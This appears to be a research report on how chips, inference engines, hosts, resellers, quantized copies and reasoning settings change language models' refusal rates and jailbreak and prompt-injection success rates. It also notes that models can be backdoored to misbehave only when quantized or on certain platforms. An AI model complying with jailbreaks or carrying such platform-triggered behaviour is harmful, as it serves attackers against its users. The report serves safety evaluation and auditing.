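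The third experiment tested whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's answers. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the experiment could detect only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, so a smaller effect remains possible. Of the 31 refusals that did flip, 28 flipped towards unsafe answers. However, this is a small sample, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

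In the fourth experiment, Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 answers whose labels had changed in the first. With the standard version of the vLLM engine, 22 labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, no labels changed and the text stayed the same word for word. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the 22 flips. The experiment does not measure how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose the 55 answers for being unstable.

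The measured effects of batching on refusals are therefore small, but the experiments used small models. None tested a flagship commercial model, which may run across many chips and reason for thousands of tokens. Kadadekar advises testers to check the effect of compressing a model's weights before that of batching, because compression has a much larger effect.

Ordinary randomness probably also matters more. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped between random seeds at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at a lower temperature. The prompts and definitions differ from Kadadekar's, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 7.8% and 0.16%.

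### A larger swing with an uncertain cause

The results of one security test varied much more between supposedly identical runs. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) describes five runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, on the same 202 questions. The weights, prompts, random seed and grading method stayed the same, yet the attack success rate ranged from 17.3% to 24.8%, a difference of 15 questions.

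The researchers attribute the variation to BF16 rounding and differences in how GPUs carry out calculations. This may be partly right, but they did not repeat the runs with batch-invariant kernels or higher precision to check. The language model that graded the answers could also have varied in its verdicts. The size of the variation is another reason for doubt. The five results have a standard deviation of 3.0 pp, close to the 2.8 pp expected if every question had a fresh 20% chance of success in each run. Rounding normally doesn't change clear-cut answers, so it could cause this much variation by itself only if a large share of the answers were borderline.

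Whatever the cause, a single run of this test could have been off by several points. In later experiments, the researchers included an unmodified baseline in each batch of runs and reported only the difference from it. A buyer comparing two GPU types can account for this variation by running the test several times on each.

### Making the results repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem on a single type of chip. When Thinking Machines Lab switched them on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They also slow the server down. A server running an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with vLLM's default kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used engine,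 adopted the same approach.

These kernels do not make an A100 and an H100 produce the same output, because the order of addition can still differ between chips. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in BF16 but calculate in FP32, which makes the errors so small that they rarely reverse the ranking of two tokens. When Cooper and colleagues tried this on three GPU types, at most 0.51% of the problems in any benchmark got different text. They then wrote kernels that also fix the order of addition across GPU types in the layers that do most of the computation. This eliminated the differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and left one problem with different text in the twelfth. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the FP32 method.

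Fixed-order kernels and greedy decoding make a model's answers repeatable, which helps with testing but does not make the model safer. An attack that works once on such a system will work every time. If a buyer repeats a test on it and gets a different answer, rounding is an unlikely explanation, so the buyer can look for a change in the weights, prompt or software.

### Faults on particular chips

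Programming mistakes on one type of chip can change answers far more than normal rounding does. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected only TPUs.

The first TPU fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were not affected, so two buyers of the same model could have got different results in the same week.

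The second fault began with a mismatch in precision on TPUs, where some steps of the calculation ran in BF16 and others in FP32. The steps could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

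A bug that deletes the most probable token could in principle defeat even a refusal whose first token has a probability of 99%, which rounding could not realistically do. Anthropic reports only lower quality, so there is no evidence that the faults made attacks more successful. Its usual checks, including safety evaluations, did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

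Differences between platforms can also be deliberate. Researchers have shown that someone can tamper with a model to make its behaviour depend on the platform it runs on.

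## Inference software and hosting companies

Changing the chip alters a model's wording far more often than it changes whether the model refuses a request. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chip, can have larger effects because it sets the exact text the model receives and adjusts the scores that determine each token. A buyer who rents access from a hosting company often cannot see which engine the company uses or what else it has changed.

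### What an engine does to a request

An engine handles a chat request in roughly four steps:

1. It converts the conversation into one long text using the model's chat template, a format with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it.
2. It splits the text into tokens and adds special ones, such as a token that marks the start.
3. It runs the model's calculations with its own kernels. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, the engine can store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them (prefix caching).
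4. It adjusts the scores of the possible next tokens according to its settings and picks one. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the answer is complete.

Engines differ in steps 1, 2 and 4 because their developers chose different defaults. These defaults change the model's prompt or settings, and a user who notices the change can usually correct it. In step 3, engines differ mainly because they round differently, and users can rarely remove these differences completely without slowing the model down.

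An inference engine's default settings can change a model's output much more than rounding differences do. Some engines apply a repetition penalty by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse recent tokens. The penalty usually divides a recent token's score by a constant if the score is positive and multiplies it by the constant if the score is negative. With a constant of 1.1, a score of 20 falls to about 18.2. That drop of 1.8 nats cuts the token's probability to about a sixth of what it was, relative to a token that has not appeared yet. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, moving a model to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap between the top two tokens by only 0.063 nats.

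### The same weights on six engines

To measure how much the inference engine matters, Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Their reference was Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers treat as the standard implementation.

The team kept the weights, 16-bit precision, prompts and GPU the same throughout, used greedy decoding and ran one request at a time. It applied the chat templates itself, so that the engines' own templates could not affect the results, and averaged 12 runs of each combination. The main tests covered mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming. For two of the models, the team also measured the attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks.

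| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ASR | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 48.9% | 84.23% | 2.0% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 48.2% | 84.15% | 2.0% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 47.3% | 84.53% | 2.0% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 42.9% | 74.30% | 2.0% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 47.1% | 84.23% | 2.0% |
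| vLLM | 78.32% | 51.8% | 83.85% | 2.0% |

The DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, varied by 16.6 percentage points (pp), and its ASR varied by 8.9 pp. The other three models, all from the Qwen3 family, varied by less than 0.4 pp on GSM8K.

On Ollama, the DeepSeek model had its worst mathematics score and its lowest ASR. Like the small models in Huang and colleagues' tests, it may have become worse at following the attackers' instructions. But a mathematics score cannot replace a security test, because on vLLM the model scored within 0.2 points of the reference in mathematics and still had the highest ASR of all.

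The 8.9-percentage-point difference may not hold for other attacks. JailbreakBench's standard list has 100 harmful requests, so if the team used that list, the difference is about nine requests. If exactly nine requests changed outcome, all in the same direction, the difference would be three times its standard error. If 25 changed, 17 one way and 8 the other, it would be less than twice its standard error. Comparing the highest of six results with the lowest also exaggerates the typical difference. Repeated runs on a single engine had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, so the engines probably did differ on these particular requests.

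Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 2.0% on every engine, including Ollama, where its mathematics score fell by 10 points. Its refusals were probably clear-cut enough that changing the engine did not affect them, although equal rates do not prove that the same requests succeeded on each engine.

### Hidden defaults

The largest losses in mathematics came from two defaults that a user could easily miss. The first was an extra start token, which Ollama added even though the team had already applied the template and asked for the prompt to go through unaltered. The templates for the Llama and DeepSeek models already include a start token, so these prompts probably began with two. LMDeploy also added an extra start token for the DeepSeek model. The second was Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which may have caused such large losses because mathematical reasoning has to repeat numbers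 and symbols.

Pape and colleagues corrected one default at a time and repeated GSM8K:

| Engine and model | Original accuracy | Without the extra start token | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30% | 82.64% (+8.34) | 75.97% (+1.67) |
| Ollama, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.87% | 69.22% (+7.35) | 73.54% (+11.67) |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.54% | 78.24% (+4.70) | no penalty tested |

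For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the two gains add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap to the reference, so they probably overlap. Neither default hurt Qwen3 4B, because its template has no start token and switching off the penalty left its score the same. A buyer therefore cannot apply one correction for Ollama to every model.

The team looked for causes only in the mathematics and science tests, so it is unknown whether the start token or the penalty also lowered the DeepSeek model's ASR on Ollama. If they did, correcting them would improve the model's reasoning but also make the model easier to jailbreak.

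### What remains after the defaults are corrected

Rounding differences between engines had smaller and less predictable effects. Switching off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points on llama.cpp. GPQA has 198 questions, so these are a net gain of seven questions and a net loss of one.

LMDeploy also broke exact ties between tokens differently from the reference, which always picks the tied token with the lowest number in the model's vocabulary. LMDeploy's kernel checks many tokens in parallel, so timing can affect which tied token it picks. Making it follow the reference rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points but changed its GSM8K score by only 0.06 points. The researchers found no numerical optimization that consistently helped or hurt, and no single layer of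 the model where the errors began.

The totals also understate how many answers changed. The DeepSeek model gave different answers under Ollama and the reference on 27.37% of the GSM8K questions, although the accuracy gap was 16.6 points. In a security test, two engines could have the same ASR even if different attacks succeed on each.

The effect also depended on the model in a separate experiment. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in five pieces of software on one GPU. With greedy decoding, vLLM's scores for the Llama and Gemma models were almost identical to the reference, but those for the Qwen model differed by 2.5 points on average. LangChain, a program that wraps around an engine, changed the Llama model's scores by an average of 4.9 points, even with the same weights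 and engine. The researchers attribute this to how LangChain handles prompts.

When Masoudian and colleagues left every setting at its default, the choice of software accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in scores, and random sampling and differing default settings accounted for the rest. Scores varied more on factual tests than on tests of social bias. Neither kind of test includes an attacker, so the attack success rate on JailbreakBench remains the most direct evidence about security.

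### Rankings hold better than scores

The engine matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better. Pape and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order as on the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark they checked. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model led Qwen3 4B by one question (35.86% to 35.35%). On the reference, Qwen3 4B had led by 2.5 points.

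The models stayed in the same order because most of their scores were far apart. The order of the two models in the jailbreak test is also reliable, since 2.0% is well below 42.9%, whichever engine produced either figure. If two models' attack success rates differ by 3 percentage points, a buyer can't rely on their order unless both ran on the same engine.

Readers often cannot check which inference engine a paper used. The CISPA team found 200 inference engines and services in use by January 2026. It also used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers published at five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 in which the researchers had run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 papers that offered no code, 36% named the engine. Of the 6,098 that linked to code on GitHub, 3,860 included a list of the software needed to run it. The team's conclusion that papers rarely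 report the engine is somewhat too strong, because a software list may reveal it, though such lists often leave out the version.

### What a hosting company can change

A company that rents an open-weight model also gets the host's inference engine, default settings and any other changes the host has made. A host may compress the weights, train them further, add a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the default settings or send requests to a related model, while keeping the model's original name (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*). Some of these changes could strengthen the safeguards and others could weaken them.

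The study uses data from the last quarter of 2025, collected by AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. Hosts mostly charged close to the official price for popular models, but they differed widely in speed, in the length of conversation they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some returned empty answers with a status code that means success. Counting these answers as refusals lowers the measured ASR. If the true ASR is 20% and a tenth of answers are lost this way, the test would report 18%. A host that accepts only short conversations can also block some very long attacks without making the model safer.

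Several of the researchers work on the AI Ping team at QingCheng.AI, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest. A routing service like AI Ping benefits when buyers believe that hosts differ greatly, so the results most favorable to it, a 37.8% saving on one model and about 90% higher speed on another, deserve the most caution. The study neither verified that the hosts ran identical weights nor measured resistance to attack.

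### Audits of hosts and resellers

Other researchers have tested whether a host's model behaves like the official one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared DeepSeek's own API for DeepSeek V4 Flash with six other hosts. They work for Tencent, whose cloud business competes with several of these hosts. In each of 12 prompts, they asked the model to choose a digit at random, and they sent every prompt 50 times. They then compared the frequencies of the answers with the probabilities that the official model reported. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a host's probabilities q and the official probabilities p is

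D = Σ q log(q/p)

and equals zero when the two match. The official API, tested against itself, scored about zero. The six hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all six differences were far too large to be chance. If the official model chose each of two digits half the time, a score of 0.12 would correspond to a host that chose one of them about 74% of the time, and 0.57 to about 97%.

These are large differences in a narrow behavior. They could come from different weights, lower precision or a different default setting. For example, the published records omit top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, so a host with a stricter default might fail the test while running the correct weights. Wu and colleagues say their method cannot identify which part changed or whether the change was deliberate.

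The differences are also weak evidence of how well the model works. On GPQA, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out long tasks on a computer, they ranged from 37.1% to 59.6%. The official API scored 53.9%, and two other hosts scored higher. DigitalOcean scored lowest, and 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts. A slow service could explain most of that result even if the model was the same.

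Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, designed an audit to catch a reseller that secretly substitutes another model. The audit asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the official model knows. Near that edge, a model tends to repeat the same answers, including the same mistakes, while other models give different ones. The auditor first asks the official model the same questions again to see how often it contradicts itself, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, p₀. If k of the reseller's n usable answers disagree with the official ones, the auditor calculates

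P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

and flags the endpoint (the address that receives the requests) if the result is below 5%.

In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 cases where a model was replaced by one in the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. The team then audited 42 endpoints on eleven resale platforms and flagged 12: seven of the ten advertised as Claude Opus 4.6, three of eleven for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of five for GLM-4.7. All 16 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers from "Opus 4.6" disagreed with the official model's, compared with 4.3% when the official model answered the same questions again. At least two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold.

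Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices. The audit flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This fits the suspicion that some resellers substitute a cheaper model to save money, but Fang and colleagues treat a flag only as evidence of a mismatch and say that finding the cause requires more.

Passing the audit also doesn't rule out compression or the diversion of some requests. All nine hosts that served compressed copies of the correct model passed. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a reseller had to divert between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the models involved, for the audit to detect it 95% of the time. A reseller that diverted 5% would probably go undetected.

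### Whether the safeguards differ as well

A detected difference is not by itself a security failure. A host can choose random digits differently and still refuse every harmful request. A test of factual answers can also miss a security failure, because a host could remove a safety filter without changing those answers. To learn about security, a tester has to send attacks to both services and compare the results.

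Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, came closest to doing this. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services whose endpoints appear in 187 research papers, and audited three of them. In safety tests of three models, measured harmfulness ranged from about 0.23 points below the official score to nearly twice that score.

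One possible cause is that some services were not running the model they advertised. Of the 24 endpoints on these services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity, and another three differed substantially from the official model. The services also did badly on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that differences in safety scores cannot establish which model produced them. A researcher who tests jailbreaks through such a service may therefore publish an ASR for a model they did not test.

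The three services are an extreme case, and their results do not transfer to established hosts that openly run open-weight models. A useful test of those hosts would send the same attacks to several of them, with identical settings and one grader. Few such tests have been published, and some recent jailbreak studies do not control for the host. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) sent 800 harmful prompts to each model, partly to study the effect of model size. It kept each route's default settings, and for Qwen2.5-72B it let the routing service OpenRouter choose the host. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of how each model runs.

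Even a developer's official service can treat customers differently. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, the vendor's safety measures redirected 29.9% of all requests to a substitute model. This happened at least once in 27.6% of trials, while the vendor reports 20.9% for the same benchmark. Organizations enrolled for verified security work face fewer restrictions, so their results can differ from those of other customers using the same model name.

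## Compressed copies of a model

Companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines often choose a compressed copy, and some hosting companies serve one under the original name. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4.5 bits, which fits on a laptop. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that developers usually evaluate the original, while phones and laptops usually run 4-bit copies.

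### Rounding weights to 16 values

Four bits can represent 16 different values. A simple method takes a group of weights, divides the largest by 7 to get a step size, and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps between −8 and 7. In this group of four, the largest weight is 0.70, so the step is 0.10:

| Original weight | Stored number | Weight in the copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
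| 0.23 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| −0.08 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

If the largest weight were 1.40, the step would double and the two smallest weights would become zero. Small groups limit this damage but take more space, because each group needs its own step size. In Kaya's main format, every 64 weights share 32 bits of such information, so each weight takes 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits. Groups of 32 need 5 bits per weight. The errors in the weights are a permanent part of the copy, unlike the rounding that happens during computation.

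GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use. Its labels run from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (about 2.5). GPTQ and AWQ are methods that usually produce 4-bit copies. Both first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. GPTQ then rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for each error. AWQ finds the weights that most affect the model's internal signals and scales them so they lose less precision.

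A label such as INT4, for 4-bit integers, covers many different files. Two INT4 copies of one model can differ in their calibration data, their group size, the layers kept at higher precision and the kernels that run them. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that safety losses depend on the quantization method and the calibration data, and that even harmless calibration data leads to some loss. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends that every published result identify the exact copy tested, because the model's name is not enough.

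### When quality holds and refusals fall

People who compress a model usually check that it still gives good answers, and they often assume that if its quality scores stay about the same, its safeguards still work. Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* by measuring quality and safety on the same compressed copies.

The study covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. It has 51 rows, one for each combination of model and format. These are 40 GGUF versions (including the baselines), five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. The main quality measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The safety tests included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar classed a copy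 as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

Nine rows met this definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The other four AWQ and GPTQ copies also refused less, but their quality fell by more than 5 points, so an ordinary quality check might have caught them.

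The 12 to 68 points come from a keyword rule that matches typical refusal phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a working report on the same 51 rows, also gives a language model's verdicts for seven of the nine. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Copy | Quality score | Refusals, keyword rule | Refusals, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −44.29 |
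| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −37.44 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −28.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −21.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −3.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −3.64 |

The remaining two rows are the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Mistral 7B. By the model grader's count, all five AWQ and GPTQ copies in the table would have qualified as hidden dangers, but the two GGUF copies would not.

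The first row shows how the shortcut can fail. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B refused 206 of 220 harmful requests (93.6%) by the keyword rule, and the GPTQ copy refused 56 (25.5%), which is the 68.18-point drop in the table. The keyword rule exaggerates the loss because the copy also changed how it worded its refusals. The model grader put the refusal rate at 100% before compression and 55.7% after. Even by that count, the copy failed to refuse almost half of the requests. A team that looked only at the quality score would have seen an improvement of 8.49 points.

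It is odd that compression improved quality. The copy wrote long answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, which Banterhearts suggests raised its score. This can hardly be the main reason, because the quality scores come from different prompts, such as summaries and programming tasks. The software may have contributed, because Kadadekar ran the baselines in Ollama but the AWQ and GPTQ copies in the transformers library. Ollama's default settings lowered Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score in tests by Pape and colleagues, so some of the gain may come from the change of software.

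The same difference in software could explain part of the 44-point drop in refusals, but probably not most of it, since Llama 3.1 8B was equally easy to jailbreak on both engines. Running the uncompressed models in transformers would show how much the software matters. The GGUF results do not have this problem, because Ollama ran both the copies and the baselines.

### Why correlations and internal probes did not help

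The relationship between quality and refusals differs between models, so a correlation pooled across them is not a reliable way to infer one from the other. Across all the copies, Banterhearts found a correlation of only about +0.12 between changes in BERTScore and changes in refusals. For Qwen2.5 1.5B alone, it was +0.935, because the copies that lost quality also lost refusals. For Phi-2, it was −0.694. The pooled figure describes neither model, and it rises to +0.489 when Llama 3.2 1B is excluded.

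Kadadekar checked 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weaker evidence of truly opposite patterns than it seems, because mixed signs would be common even if quality and safety were unrelated. Each of the six models would then be equally likely to show either sign, and all six would agree in only about one pairing in 32. Most of the individual correlations are also very uncertain, since each model had at most about eight copies. Still, a quality score could replace a safety test only if it rose and fell with refusals in nearly every model, and these scores did not.

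Kadadekar also looked inside 17 original and compressed models for signs that would reveal the dangerous copies. One probe used the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that is strongly linked to whether it refuses. The direction hardly changed in any compressed copy (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), including those that had stopped refusing many requests. A model can keep the same direction while its internal activity moves less far along it for a particular request. Kaya also measured that movement and found that it changed even in copies that refused as often as before.

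Two other probes, which measured the model's uncertainty about its first word and changes in its confidence, did no better. In a fourth, neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of safe and dangerous copies, so the probe could not be used to distinguish them.

Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. Kadadekar combined four such changes into a score that flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and placed 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. Kadadekar set the score's thresholds on these same copies, so the score may do worse on new ones. It also requires refusals to analyse, and a team that has already sent harmful requests to collect them can grade the answers directly.

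### Milder formats and conflicting results

The milder GGUF formats did much better. In Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M copies, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points according to the model grader. At Q5_K_M, the largest fall was 0.68 points, and the bigger changes were increases. These figures do not prove that the safeguards are intact, because Banterhearts calculates that its tests could reliably detect only changes of about 18 points. Also, all the requests were single-turn, and no human checked the grades.

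Other studies of 4-bit copies found smaller losses than Kadadekar did. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, compared nine models with their 4-bit AWQ copies. The attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of them, but it rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B, which was already the weakest model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) sent harmful English prompts to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AWQ changed the share of unsafe answers by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is about as much as the results varied between runs, or less.

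Kaya's results differ from Kadadekar's even for the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies had refusal rates more than 20 points below the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy's compliance rate was 5.2 points lower than the original's. The two researchers used different prompts, software and group sizes (128 for Kadadekar, 64 for Kaya), and only Kaya ran the originals and these copies in the same software. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but a buyer who knew only that a copy was "Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ, INT4" could not tell which result to expect.

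### Why two copies of equal size can behave differently

Audits might disagree because some models are more sensitive to any disturbance of their weights. Kaya tested this explanation by disturbing the weights in other ways.

Kaya's standard 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognizing harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Compression raised Qwen2.5 3B's share of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

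If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding errors, the 4-bit copy is W + E. Kaya built models of the form

W + aE

for several values of a. With a = −1, every error has its original size but the opposite sign. Kaya also made copies in which the errors were shuffled or replaced by random noise of the same size.

On average, the shuffled and random errors changed the models' behaviour by about one point or less. The real errors had a larger effect, which grew roughly in proportion to a. Reversing their sign appeared to reverse the effect, though the reversed results were not significant by themselves. The change in refusals therefore depended on the pattern of the errors, and their overall size would not have predicted it.

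This also explains why a general quality check can miss the change. At a = ½, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original did, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower. Here the model refused more often, but the same check could also miss an increase in compliance.

A malicious developer can exploit this dependence on the errors. Kaya notes that earlier researchers built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. Testing the full-precision model would not reveal the problem.

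Kaya studied only three small models and graded most answers with a language model. None of the 8-bit copies changed significantly, so Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. The two models tested in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, did not change significantly either, but Kaya found no measurement that predicts which 4-bit copies will change, and advises comparing each one with its original.

### Larger models

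Most tests of refusals in compressed copies stop at about 8 billion parameters. Some evidence on larger models comes from a related technique that compresses the key-value (KV) cache, the engine's temporary store of results for the text so far, but does not change the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

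The overall refusal rate can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, as with a change of engine. The full paper, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), gives results for Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.4%, but the model complied with about 19 of the 120 requests it had refused before and refused about 22 others. At 2 bits, the refusal rate fell to 6.6%.

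*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, by Chang, Zhang and colleagues, examines models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whose weights were compressed to 3–4 bits. Compression degraded performance much more on some inputs than on others, and the affected inputs were largely the same across compression methods (an average correlation of 0.82). The inputs were ordinary web text, so the study shows that averages can hide damage in large models too, but not whether compression makes refusals less reliable.

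### Protecting safeguards during compression

Researchers have proposed ways to protect a model's safeguards before, during and after compression. *Aligned but Fragile* trains the original model's safety behaviour to withstand later changes to the weights. Critical Weight Protection identifies the weights that matter most for safety and preserves them during quantization, without retraining. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety behaviour as part of compression, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety objective to the compression process. Q-resafe repairs the compressed copy by bringing its safety behaviour back towards the original's.

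A buyer who downloads a finished copy can use only the last of these, and only with the skill and computing power to modify the model. The others depend on the developer or whoever made the copy. All of them also need a way to decide which behaviour is safe, usually a set of example requests, and a copy could keep refusing those requests but stop refusing others. Kadadekar did not test such methods, but argues that repaired copies also need direct safety tests, because a good quality score is as weak a guide to their safety as it is for ordinary copies.

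## Settings, filters, tools and agent programs around the model

A company that uses a model through its developer's API decides whether the model reasons before answering, what standing instructions it gets, which filters check its work, what it can access and which program runs it, but not how the weights are stored. Some of these choices have changed an attack success rate (ASR) far more than any measured change of chip or inference engine. Some also change how much damage a successful attack does, which an ASR does not measure.

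### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model reason at length before it replies does not change which messages an attacker can send. It gives the model more opportunity to detect manipulation, as Timm and colleagues suggest, but also to produce a justification for following a planted instruction.

The largest effect of a single setting comes from Cisco's study, in which Conley and Chang ran the same evaluation on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. Reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) from 88.30% to 43.47%, a fall of 44.83 percentage points (pp), and the single-turn ASR from 34.15% to 23.98%. Chance could shift the multi-turn difference by roughly 5 pp in either direction, or somewhat more. A buyer who read the score for one mode and deployed the other would misjudge the multi-turn ASR by a factor of about two. Even with reasoning on, Grok failed more often than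 any OpenAI or Anthropic model in the study.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1 show that reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, does not always improve security. Except in the Grok row, the table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for prompt injection, measured without injection detectors.

| Model and test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
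|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks | 88.30% | 43.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding agent | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding agent, stronger attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding agent, stronger attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% |

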